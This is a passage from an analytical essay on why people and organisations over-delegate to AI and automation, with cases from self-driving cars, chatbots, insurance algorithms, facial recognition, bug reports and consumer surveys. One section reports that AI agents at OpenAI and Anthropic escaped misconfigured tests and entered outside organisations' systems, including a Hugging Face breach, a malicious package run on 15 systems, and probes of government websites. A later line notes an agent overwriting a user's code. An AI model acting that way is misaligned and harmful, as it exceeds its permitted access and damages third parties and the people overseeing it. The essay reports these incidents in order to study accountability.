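It can also take months to establish whether the system was driving. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but they have not confirmed that it was active. In a separate, fatal crash, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). A driver who overrides the system is not over-delegating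 at that moment.

Even with a complete list of victims, we could infer little about drivers' motives without data on exposure, meaning how far people drive with the system on and where. Suppose that drivers stop watching the road once every 100 miles, both on motorways and in cities. Suppose also that one lapse in 100,000 kills the driver on a motorway and one in 50,000 kills a pedestrian in a city. The table shows how many people would die in 100 million miles of driving.

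| Where people use the system | Drivers killed | Pedestrians killed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% motorway, 10% city | 9 | 2 |
| 10% motorway, 90% city | 1 | 18 |

Drivers are equally inattentive in both rows. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that drivers are reckless with their own lives, and someone who saw only the second might conclude that they don't care about pedestrians.

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles people drive with these systems on. Researchers could then calculate crash rates, but they would also need to know how often drivers look away on each kind of road. Cameras inside the car could measure this directly, without relying on data from fatal crashes.

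### How a fatal risk comes to feel small

Everyone knows that a crash at 70 mph can be fatal, so drivers who stop watching the road probably know how much they could lose. They are more likely to misjudge the probability of a crash, and ordinary experience does little to correct them.

Suppose someone who plays a phone game while the car steers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on each trip. Over a year of 500 trips, the chance of death is about 5%, which almost nobody would accept to play a game. But about 95 out of 100 such drivers will finish the year alive. If the risk per trip were ten times smaller, more than 99 would. A safe year is therefore almost useless for telling the two risks apart, although it may feel like good evidence that the car can drive unsupervised.

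As with the mistaken delegator in the checking model, making the consequences worse would not help this driver much, since they already include death.

Drivers do seem to pay less attention as they get used to driver assistance. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent 20 volunteers cars with driver assistance and filmed them driving for a month. Those whose cars could both steer and control their speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the beginning. The study was small and short. The drivers may also have learned when it was fairly safe to look away, in which case not all of the change was over-delegation.

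A false sense of safety may not be the only cause of the decline. The NTSB cites research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation because it is hard to stay alert with nothing to do. A driver could be fully aware of the danger and still stop paying attention. That might explain the Delray Beach crash, but not a week of playing a game.

The car's design also affects how inattentive a driver can become. At Williston, Autopilot let the driver go almost six minutes without touching the wheel. Tesla then shortened the delay before the warnings, but in the conditions at Mountain View it would still have been three minutes. The NTSB also regards hands on the wheel as a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. The warnings are necessary because drivers' fear for their own lives isn't enough to keep them watching.

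Testing the felt-stakes claim requires asking drivers how dangerous they think a trip is before filming how closely they watch the road. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could infer from these drivers' carelessness that they all felt safe, and the claim could never be proved wrong. The Mountain View driver's text message is a rare piece of independent evidence, and it suggests that he saw the danger clearly at least once that week.

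The willingness brake can't be defended this way, because it predicts restraint wherever the stakes really are high and the delegator bears the consequences. These crashes show that it can fail even when the delegator's life is at stake. They can't show how often it fails, since drivers who refuse to use the system, or who watch it closely, don't appear in crash reports.

### Whom should the car protect?

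People show their self-interest much more clearly when asked directly about dying. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed Americans about fully self-driving cars in situations where either the passengers or a larger number of pedestrians must die. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when asked which car they would want for themselves, people preferred one that protected its passengers.

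They also disliked the government requiring self-driving cars to minimise total deaths. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with such a requirement and 59 without one.

Someone who would really let ten strangers die to save their own life values each stranger's life at less than a tenth of their own. That is far below the weight of about 2 in Crockett and colleagues' experiment with electric shocks, and low enough for the cost-bearer claim to hold in most of the earlier examples. But the choices were hypothetical, and many people would be thinking of family members in the car. The survey also concerned what cars should do in a very rare emergency, not how closely people would watch the cars.

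If buyers get what they want, manufacturers will build cars that put passengers first, and people outside the car will bear more of the danger, as pedestrians do in Peltzman's argument about seat belts. But people who value their own lives this highly should also be the most attentive when supervising a car that might kill them. The survey made respondents consider the possibility of dying when they chose, whereas nothing on a familiar commute prompts a driver to consider it before picking up the phone.

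## Cases in which customers, patients or other outsiders paid

The claim that who bears the cost predicts over-delegation to AI should hold up best in cases where the first loss falls on a customer, a patient or a stranger. An airline whose chatbot misinforms a passenger risks little more than a refund, whereas a driver who stops watching the road may die along with anyone the car hits. To test the claim, we need to know what the delegator handed over, which check it skipped, who lost first and how much of the loss came back to the delegator.

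### A fare the chatbot got wrong

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund six days after the first purchase, and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February 2023.

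In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay the customer, Moffatt, 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what a chatbot told people, and that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. The second argument would have left customers to check the chatbot's answers themselves. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to compare one part of a website with another.

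Before the ruling, the airline had made money from the mistake. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at the full fare, so the wrong answer helped to sell two tickets. Air Canada's cost share was therefore below zero, like that of the manager whose billing agent overcharges customers. The ruling made Air Canada pay the whole measured loss in this one case. But if the chatbot had misled 20 customers in the same way and only Moffatt had gone to the tribunal, Air Canada would have paid for 5% of the damage.

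Even a 5% share, about $33 for each misled customer, should have been enough to prompt a check. Two such customers would justify spending $50 of an employee's time to compare the chatbot's answer with the policy, and that one comparison would protect everyone who asked later. It seems more likely that nobody thought to look than that the airline weighed the cost and decided against checking.

The case is also weak evidence about AI, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI.

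### Nursing care and UnitedHealth's algorithm

Much more money is at stake in the dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer saves money whenever it declines to cover a nursing facility stay.

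In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered that is critical of the insurers, summarises their allegations. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families named in the suit paid around $220,000 between them.

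The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying because of nH Predict, an algorithm from its subsidiary naviHealth that forecasts how long a patient will need care by comparing them with past patients. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed such denials, and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the delegation very differently. According to the memorandum, nH Predict helps nurses and therapists, whom naviHealth calls care coordinators, plan a patient's discharge and decide when to review the case. Coordinators can approve further care, but only physicians can refuse it, and they do so "without relying on nH Predict". On this account, the company never handed the decision to a machine, and it added an extra check to refusals, where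 a mistake would hurt the patient.

The truth could lie between the two accounts. Someone has to choose when to review whether a patient still needs care, and each review can end coverage. An algorithm that influences the date could therefore shorten stays without deciding any case, although UnitedHealth says the coordinator has the final say on the schedule. HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, coordinators had a reason to accept a bad forecast even though the patient would bear the harm.

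No court has decided which account is right. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claim that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions to proceed, along with a related claim of bad faith. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, expressly leaves open whether nH Predict is used to decide coverage. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether the tool was meant to replace physicians' judgement and how much the company expected to save on this kind of care by buying naviHealth.

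Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. One way the plaintiffs want to measure damages is by how much members overpaid for their insurance, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). An overpaid premium may be far smaller than the price of a year in a nursing home, so even if the plaintiffs win, UnitedHealth might bear only part of the loss. So far it has faced legal costs and official scrutiny.

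### What investigators have found about denials

Official investigations have established more than the lawsuit has, though not about nH Predict itself. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on internal documents from three large insurers. UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for advance approval of post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process.

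The rise doesn't prove that automation made the decisions worse. Refusals increased in one test of an automated model, and the company attributed this in its minutes to evidence that the first reviewers had missed. The Senate staff call the figures troubling whether software or people made the decisions.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the government's health inspectorate, HHS OIG, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of them. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The reversal rate was 97% for refusals issued by naviHealth, which handled half of all the requests. For UnitedHealth's own members it was 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care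 denials*.

HEALTH CARE un-covered treats the 97% as evidence about decisions "tied to an algorithm". However, UnitedHealth says care coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the month the inspectors studied. If that is true, naviHealth's staff made those refusals without nH Predict.

The 97% figure is also not an error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some may send better records when they do. Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade group, accused the inspectors of ignoring wide variations in the cost and quality of post-hospital care.

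The low rate of appeals is more informative about who pays. Of 10,000 requests, insurers would refuse 1,200, patients would appeal 216 of the refusals, and insurers would reverse about 205. If half of the 984 refusals that nobody appealed were also wrong, insurers would have corrected only 29% of their mistakes.

Even when an insurer reverses a wrongful refusal, it loses very little unless a court or regulator adds a penalty. It pays for the care it should have covered, plus some administration. A wrongful refusal that is never reversed can save it money. In the checking model, a selfish insurer would therefore spend nothing on preventing wrongful refusals.

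It would still spend money to prevent wrongful approvals, and the Senate staff found signs of this at another insurer, CVS. The company tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" of admissions and concluded that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that CVS thought warranted refusal. CVS called these "Mistake" approvals in its documents, and in testing they were ten times as common for post-hospital care as for acute hospital care. CVS also shelved a plan to require fewer advance requests, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

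This is better evidence for the cost-bearer claim than a list of injured patients, because it shows a company counting the errors that it would pay for. The comparison is incomplete without knowing how hard CVS looked for wrongful refusals. The case may also have little to do with carelessness. The Senate staff conclude that insurers intentionally targeted expensive care. An insurer that wants the refusals is more like the participants who turned a dial towards profit than a delegator who skips a check.

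Political pressure may shift some of the burden back to insurers. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that the company and other large insurers now claim to be reducing the burden of advance approval on patients.

### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

When police delegate too much to facial recognition software, the first harm can be a person's loss of freedom. A detective submits a security camera image, and the software searches a database of photographs for similar faces. The detective is then supposed to find independent evidence before arresting anyone.

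*Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025), found that 15 US police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without other evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own rules. In all eight wrongful arrests the reporters identified, police had skipped at least one basic step, such as checking an alibi.

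Some checks on facial recognition matches were worthless because they depended on the match itself. In one case, the software chose Robert Williams because he resembled a man in a video of watches being stolen from a shop. A security contractor who had seen only the video, not the theft, then picked his photograph from a line-up, and Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 on suspicion of the theft. Her choice confirmed only the resemblance, but an officer could sincerely believe it was a second, independent piece of evidence.

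Police held Williams for about 30 hours. In 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a facial-recognition match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. The officers themselves probably bore little of the cost. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) examined civil rights cases in 44 large US jurisdictions and found that officers personally paid 0.02% of the money plaintiffs received.

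This case fits the cost-bearer claim if we count the detective as the delegator, since the detective decides how much to check and bears almost none of the financial loss. We could also count the city of Detroit, which writes the rules and pays the settlement, and which made its rules stricter after paying. But it did so as part of a legal agreement, so we can't tell whether the expense alone would have led to the change.

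### Bug reports and office documents

Some delegators send unchecked work to people who then have to check it. The volunteers who maintain curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, have received many reports of security flaws that a chatbot had made up. The people who sent these reports had delegated both the search and the writing, and often had not tested whether the flaw existed.

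Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) that about 20% of the security reports it received in the first half of 2025 appeared to be careless AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports identified a real vulnerability. Three or four members of a team of seven reviewed each report, usually for at least half an hour each. A report that takes ten minutes to generate can therefore take up two hours of volunteers' time.

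The senders bore very little of this burden. Curl's maintainers could ban an account or mock the report in public, but a ban does little to deter someone who can open another account. Senders could also earn a reward. By the time curl ended its rewards in January 2026, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of about $1,150. Even a 1% chance of the average reward is worth about $11, which is decent pay for ten minutes' work in much of the world.

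Stenberg reduced what people could gain from sending a bad report by ending the rewards, but the curl team still had to read the reports. Many senders may also have believed the chatbot. An inexperienced person can't easily tell a real memory error from an invented one, so the curl team in effect has to supply the expertise.

Colleagues can waste each other's time in the same way. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2025) defines workslop as AI output that looks like good work but doesn't advance the task. In a survey of 1,150 full-time US workers, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients estimated that they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance.

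The researchers used these answers and the workers' salaries to calculate a loss of $186 a month for each affected worker, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The figure doesn't subtract the time the senders saved. If a manager saves three hours on a report and a colleague spends two repairing it, the company still saves an hour overall.

The survey also relies on recipients to recognise AI output and estimate their own losses, and someone annoyed by a document may overstate both AI's role in it and the losses it caused. BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, carried out the research with Stanford's Social Media Lab. BetterUp's customers are employers who want their staff to work together better, so a large estimate could help it sell coaching.

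Senders of workslop suffer more than senders of false bug reports because they have to keep working with the people they annoy. About half of the recipients thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability afterwards. But the company pays both people's wages, so if it told its staff to use AI more, it is the delegator and bears most of the loss itself. The same document therefore supports the cost-bearer claim if we treat the employee as the delegator, and counts against it if we treat the company as the delegator.

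### AI developers whose agents broke out of tests

In July 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that a malicious package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

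The outside organisations were harmed first, but the developers then suffered consequences too. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted its external cyber tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A US senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September.

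Companies competing to release the next model may well lose more from weeks of delay than the organisations their agents entered lost from the damage. If either developer had foreseen this, self-interest alone would have been reason enough to isolate the tests better. Misjudged safeguards therefore explain the incidents at least as well as indifference to outsiders does. Some of the developers' later losses were also voluntary, since a developer that pauses training to improve its safeguards is choosing to check more.

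### Savings, volume and weak complaints

An outsider suffered first in all six cases, if the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, but the delegators had other reasons not to check.

| Delegator | What it gained by not checking | How outsiders could object | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Staff time and two full fares | Emails, then a tribunal | $812.02 |
| UnitedHealth (alleged) | Reviewers' time and the price of care | Appeal to the insurer, then a lawsuit | Legal costs and scrutiny so far |
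| Police | Detectives' time | A criminal defence, then a lawsuit | $300,000 in Detroit, little for officers |
| People reporting flaws to curl | Hours of analysis and a possible reward | A ban or public criticism | Almost nothing |
| Senders of workslop | Time spent writing | A complaint to the sender or a manager | Some loss of reputation |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Faster and simpler testing | Public disclosure and regulators | Delays and official inquiries |

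Weak complaint routes are part of the cost-bearer claim, not a competing explanation. The delegator's share of the cost stays low when a patient doesn't appeal or a volunteer can't bill anyone.

The time saved by delegating could also explain the over-delegation in these cases. Testing a bug report takes hours, so a person who generates them for a living would be tempted to skip it even if each false report cost him a dollar. None of these cases includes two delegators who save the same amount of time but bear different shares of the loss.

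High volume can explain why an organisation doesn't review each answer or request, but not why it fails to test the system. A company that makes a million decisions can spread the cost of one test over all of them, so volume should make testing more attractive. Air Canada could have discovered that its chatbot misdescribed a policy without reading every conversation. When an organisation with a large volume of work skips even this cheap check, it either doesn't expect to pay for the errors or hasn't thought of them.

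People also misjudged reliability in several of the cases. Detectives treated a match as an identification, and the developers' tests were less isolated than they thought. If ignorance was the only problem, an organisation should correct such a mistake quickly once it discovers it. Air Canada partly did so. By February 2023 an employee had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and had noted the problem so that the company could correct them, but the company still refused to refund Moffatt and resisted the claim for another year. Ignorance cannot explain that resistance, though it could explain the original error.

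### Who complains

Outsiders who lose money have a reason to make the loss public, while people who harm only themselves can keep quiet, as Grigorev could have done. Moffatt had to start a case to get a refund, and the tribunal published the details.

Differences in reporting can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose that careless delegation harms 1,000 delegators and 1,000 outsiders to the same extent. If 1 in 100 delegators tells the story publicly and 10 in 100 outsiders complain in a way that leaves a record, a researcher will find 10 cases of harm to delegators and 100 of harm to outsiders. Outsiders will appear in 91% of the known cases, although they suffered half of the harm.

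Companies' errors are also more likely to become public when outsiders bear the cost than when the company does. Any patient who is refused a nursing stay can take the story to a lawyer or a newspaper. An insurer that wrongly approves a stay loses money, but the patient won't object, so probably only the insurer's own auditors will notice, and their reports stay inside the company. CVS's "Mistake" approvals became public because a Senate subcommittee demanded the documents.

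Some outsiders don't report the harm, such as the refused patients who never appealed, or a defendant who pleads guilty without learning that facial recognition led the police to him. But delegators who harm themselves may be even less likely to report it.

A list of cases in which outsiders were harmed also leaves out the cases in which the delegator was harmed. It can show that third-party harm happens and how much of the loss returns to the delegator. Without the other cases for comparison, it can't show that people become careless because others will bear the harm, just as a list of left-handed drivers who crashed can't show that left-handed people drive badly.

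To avoid this problem, researchers would have to start from delegated tasks instead of complaints. The health inspectors did part of this by counting every admission request at 19 insurers in one month. The next step would be to draw a few hundred refusals that nobody appealed, add an equal number of approvals, and ask independent doctors to judge both. If an insurer wrongly refused patients far more often than it wrongly approved them, that would show that its errors favoured the insurer.

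### Organisations that check because outsiders could be hurt

Bearing little of the cost does not always lead to carelessness, since many hospitals test the software they use on patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested it for bias.

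That is far from universal, and the hospitals were reporting on their own behaviour. Still, a majority did work that mainly protects other people. It is harder to say whether they do more of it because patients are at risk. The survey would be more useful if it compared models that affect patients with models that affect only the hospital's income, such as those that predict unpaid bills. If hospitals tested their billing models more thoroughly than their clinical ones, that would support the cost-bearer claim, and the reverse would count against it.

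Aviation is a stricter example. US regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about once in a billion hours of flight. Manufacturers spend years demonstrating this, although the people at risk are passengers and crew rather than the manufacturers' engineers. No comparable requirement applies to the software a company uses on its own accounts.

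In aviation, pilots die with their passengers, crashes are impossible to hide, and an airline with a reputation for them will lose its customers. Regulators can also ground a whole fleet. Much of the harm from a mistake therefore falls on the organisations that could have prevented it, so aviation's caution doesn't show how they would act if they bore none of that harm.

Delegation to software has failed where outside oversight was weaker. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that could push the aircraft's nose down on the reading of a single sensor contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Regulators had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had plenty to lose, and later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, but it had misjudged how pilots would respond when the software went wrong.

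Some people check AI output carefully without a regulator or much prospect of a penalty. In the autumn of 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, praised Joshua Rogers, a security researcher who had used AI tools to examine curl and sent a long list of possible flaws, which led to dozens of corrections. Curl's volunteers had to read his reports, and they were no more able to penalize him for a bad one than they were other submitters. Rogers had the skill to judge what the tools produced and a professional reputation to protect. Most of the people who submitted invented flaws probably lacked these.

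## Surveys and studies of delegation over one's own money and health

Someone who lets an AI agent invest her savings will probably bear any loss herself, unlike an insurer whose software denies care to a patient. If self-interest keeps people from delegating too much to AI, it should do so here. Most people tell pollsters that they want to keep control of their money, but it is less clear that they act that way, especially when they only ask an AI for advice and make the decision themselves.

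### How much people would let an agent spend

Ipsos surveyed 1,500 US adults about AI shopping in February 2026. *Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 15% would give an AI full autonomy to buy things for them. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* puts the share at 27% in Gen Z and 4% among Gen X and younger baby boomers. Another 557 respondents would let an AI buy some things, depending on the product or the cost.

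When Ipsos asked those 557 people what purchase amounts they would allow, 22% chose under $10, 26% chose $10 to $49, 23% chose $50 to $99, 16% chose $100 to $249 and 8% chose $250 or more. These figures add up to 95%, so each person probably chose one band, as the most they would let the AI spend. On that reading, 73% would let it spend at least $10, 47% at least $50, 24% at least $100 and 8% at least $250. Wilson concludes instead that 48% would allow purchases under $50 and only 16% would allow purchases over $100, but people who chose higher bands would presumably allow smaller purchases too.

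YouGov found a similar limit in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which it designed with a director at the payments company Visa. In the survey, 42% said they were likely to let an AI shop for them, but only about one in five of that group would let it spend more than $100 without authorisation.

People therefore say they would delegate less as the possible loss grows, as the willingness brake predicts. But a limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. An agent that may spend up to $50 at a time can lose $500 in ten purchases without requesting approval.

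The answers also depend heavily on the question. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans in a survey by the marketing agency Croud were open to letting an AI buy something without approving the individual transaction themselves. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers and found that at most 11% would let an AI make the purchase decision, even in low-stakes categories such as household supplies. Someone who would let an AI reorder their usual detergent but not choose the brand could answer yes to Croud and no to Gartner. The Ipsos poll contains both kinds of answer. If its percentages refer to all 1,500 adults, 15% would let an AI buy without conditions and another 37% would with conditions, for a total of 52%.

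### Letting an AI manage a bank account

The most careful survey on money is *AI Consumer Research*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. In April 2026, the research company Yonder, working for the FCA, surveyed 5,026 adults with a bank account, using quotas to match the population. Each person read about one of five services, in three versions. In the first, the AI only makes recommendations. In the second, it can act but asks permission each time. In the third, it acts by itself within rules or goals the customer has set, and reports what it has done.

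Overall, 36% said they would definitely or probably use the first version, 30% the second, and 20% the third. The table shows the results for each service.

| Service | Recommends | Acts with permission | Acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between one's own accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
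| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |

People were less willing to use the AI as it gained control, but their willingness did not clearly depend on how much they could lose. The least popular service only moves money between accounts the customer already owns, so the likely cost of a mistake is an overdraft fee or a late bill. More people would let an AI take out loans or invest their savings, which could cost them far more. Giving the AI full control also did not reduce willingness more for investing than for other services. Willingness fell by about 41% between the first and third versions for saving and investing, and by 48% for insurance. People may be reacting to the thought of software moving their money, whatever the amount. They may also see little use for the transfer service.

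The question order probably exaggerates the overall fall. Everyone read the three versions in the same order, so the last could seem extreme compared with the others.

In the FCA's results, people who expected AI to reduce mistakes outnumbered those who expected more mistakes by 20 percentage points when the AI only made recommendations. When it acted alone, those who expected more mistakes led by 13 points. Much of the reluctance to delegate therefore comes from doubts about reliability, which a good enough system could change. When asked what would make them more likely to use AI for their finances, 30% put a proven record of accuracy among their top three reasons.

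Another 24% chose none of the twelve reasons, and the FCA describes them as people whom nothing would persuade. They are the closest match to the willingness brake, which requires people to stay reluctant even if the technology improves. However, people who had never thought about the matter may also have chosen "none of the above", and three quarters of respondents named at least one thing that would make them more willing.

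### Turning down a better decision maker

Economists have tested this reluctance with real payments. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants could delegate to an AI agent or a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even after the researchers told them that the agents outperformed them. They were still more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, so distrust of machines is a poor explanation. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people like to make their own decisions.

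In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp found that most people value making a choice even when it has no practical benefit, though a substantial minority would rather not choose. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants in a negotiation game could use an AI as an adviser or as a delegate that negotiated for them. The delegate produced the largest gains, but 44% preferred the adviser and only 19% the delegate. Refusing to delegate also hurt the other players, who received worse offers as a result.

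These experiments are the best support so far for the idea that people keep control at their own expense, but they don't show that people become more reluctant to give it up when the stakes are higher. Suppose a participant's forecasts are right 60% of the time and the AI's 75%, and a correct forecast pays €2. Keeping control costs her an average of 30 cents. If she enjoys deciding for herself enough to pay 50 cents for it, she is right to keep control. If a correct forecast paid €2,000, keeping control would cost her an average of €300, and she would have to value it at more than that to make the same choice. Unless the taste for control grows with the stakes, higher stakes should lead people to delegate more to a system they know is better.

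People also aren't always reluctant to delegate. *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes a lottery experiment in which most participants were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the option with the highest average payout. Fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to predict what they would have chosen. Perhaps people give up control more easily when they can state the rule the machine will follow, which is hard to do for a chatbot.

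RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* reports that people in a set of cooperation games were more likely to delegate again after delegation had earned them more money. This is sensible if past earnings show how good the system is. But if serious failures are rare, a run of good results proves little. The same problem arises when drivers stop watching the road because nothing has gone wrong so far.

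People may also be more forgiving of AI mistakes than they expect. Mitchell (2026), in *UK consumers wary of AI shopping agents & payments*, reports a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults for the payments company ACI Worldwide, in which 60% said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after a single mistake. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants changed their opinion of an AI's accuracy only about half as much as the evidence justified, and that those opinions strongly predicted whether they delegated. The experiment involved grammar, travel and image questions, so it can't show what shoppers would do. Still, people who are slow to revise a good opinion of a system will keep delegating after it starts to fail. Jason Lemkin, for example, continued with Replit's agent after it had overwritten his code.

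### Asking a chatbot about one's health

Few people let an AI make medical decisions for them, but many ask it for information. In a 2024 survey by the health research organisation KFF, 17% of US adults said they used chatbots at least monthly for health information or advice. The share is probably higher now, since chatbots have become much more popular. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults used them in February 2026, and roughly half of those users did so daily.

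Neither figure shows how many people then act without seeing a clinician. Asking what a blood test measures before an appointment involves almost no delegation. But a person who asks whether chest pain needs an ambulance, and stays at home because the answer is no, has in effect delegated the decision, even though no agent acted for them.

People say they are warier of delegating health tasks than most other tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). Each person rated one task from each of nine areas of life. The average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.07 for personal finance, 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health. Participants wanted to hand over the entire task in 17% of answers about finance and about 10%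 of those about physical health. Since 62% of the sample described their attitude to AI as positive, the general population would probably be more reluctant to delegate.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked participants how much each task affected their own long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. Trust in the AI strongly predicted how much people wanted to delegate, but neither of these answers did once the analysis controlled for trust and several other factors.

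That seems to count against both the cost-bearer claim and the felt-stakes claim. But people may trust an AI less because a task matters to them, and if so, comparing only people with equal trust would hide an effect of the stakes. The analysis also compared tasks within the same area of life, so it would miss any general caution about health. "People you care about" also excludes strangers, and Longoni and colleagues did find a difference between choosing medical care for oneself and for an average person.

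People who keep the final decision can still choose badly. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested 1,298 people in the UK using short descriptions of medical problems, from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked, such as a search engine.

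When given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people who used other sources. Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed. In many conversations, participants left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it.

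The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants' health was also not at risk, and people in real pain would have known more about their symptoms and had more reason to describe them fully. Even so, the study shows how someone can sincerely misjudge a medical chatbot's reliability. A patient may read that a model gets 95% of cases right, but that figure assumes a complete description of the case, and hers will be incomplete.

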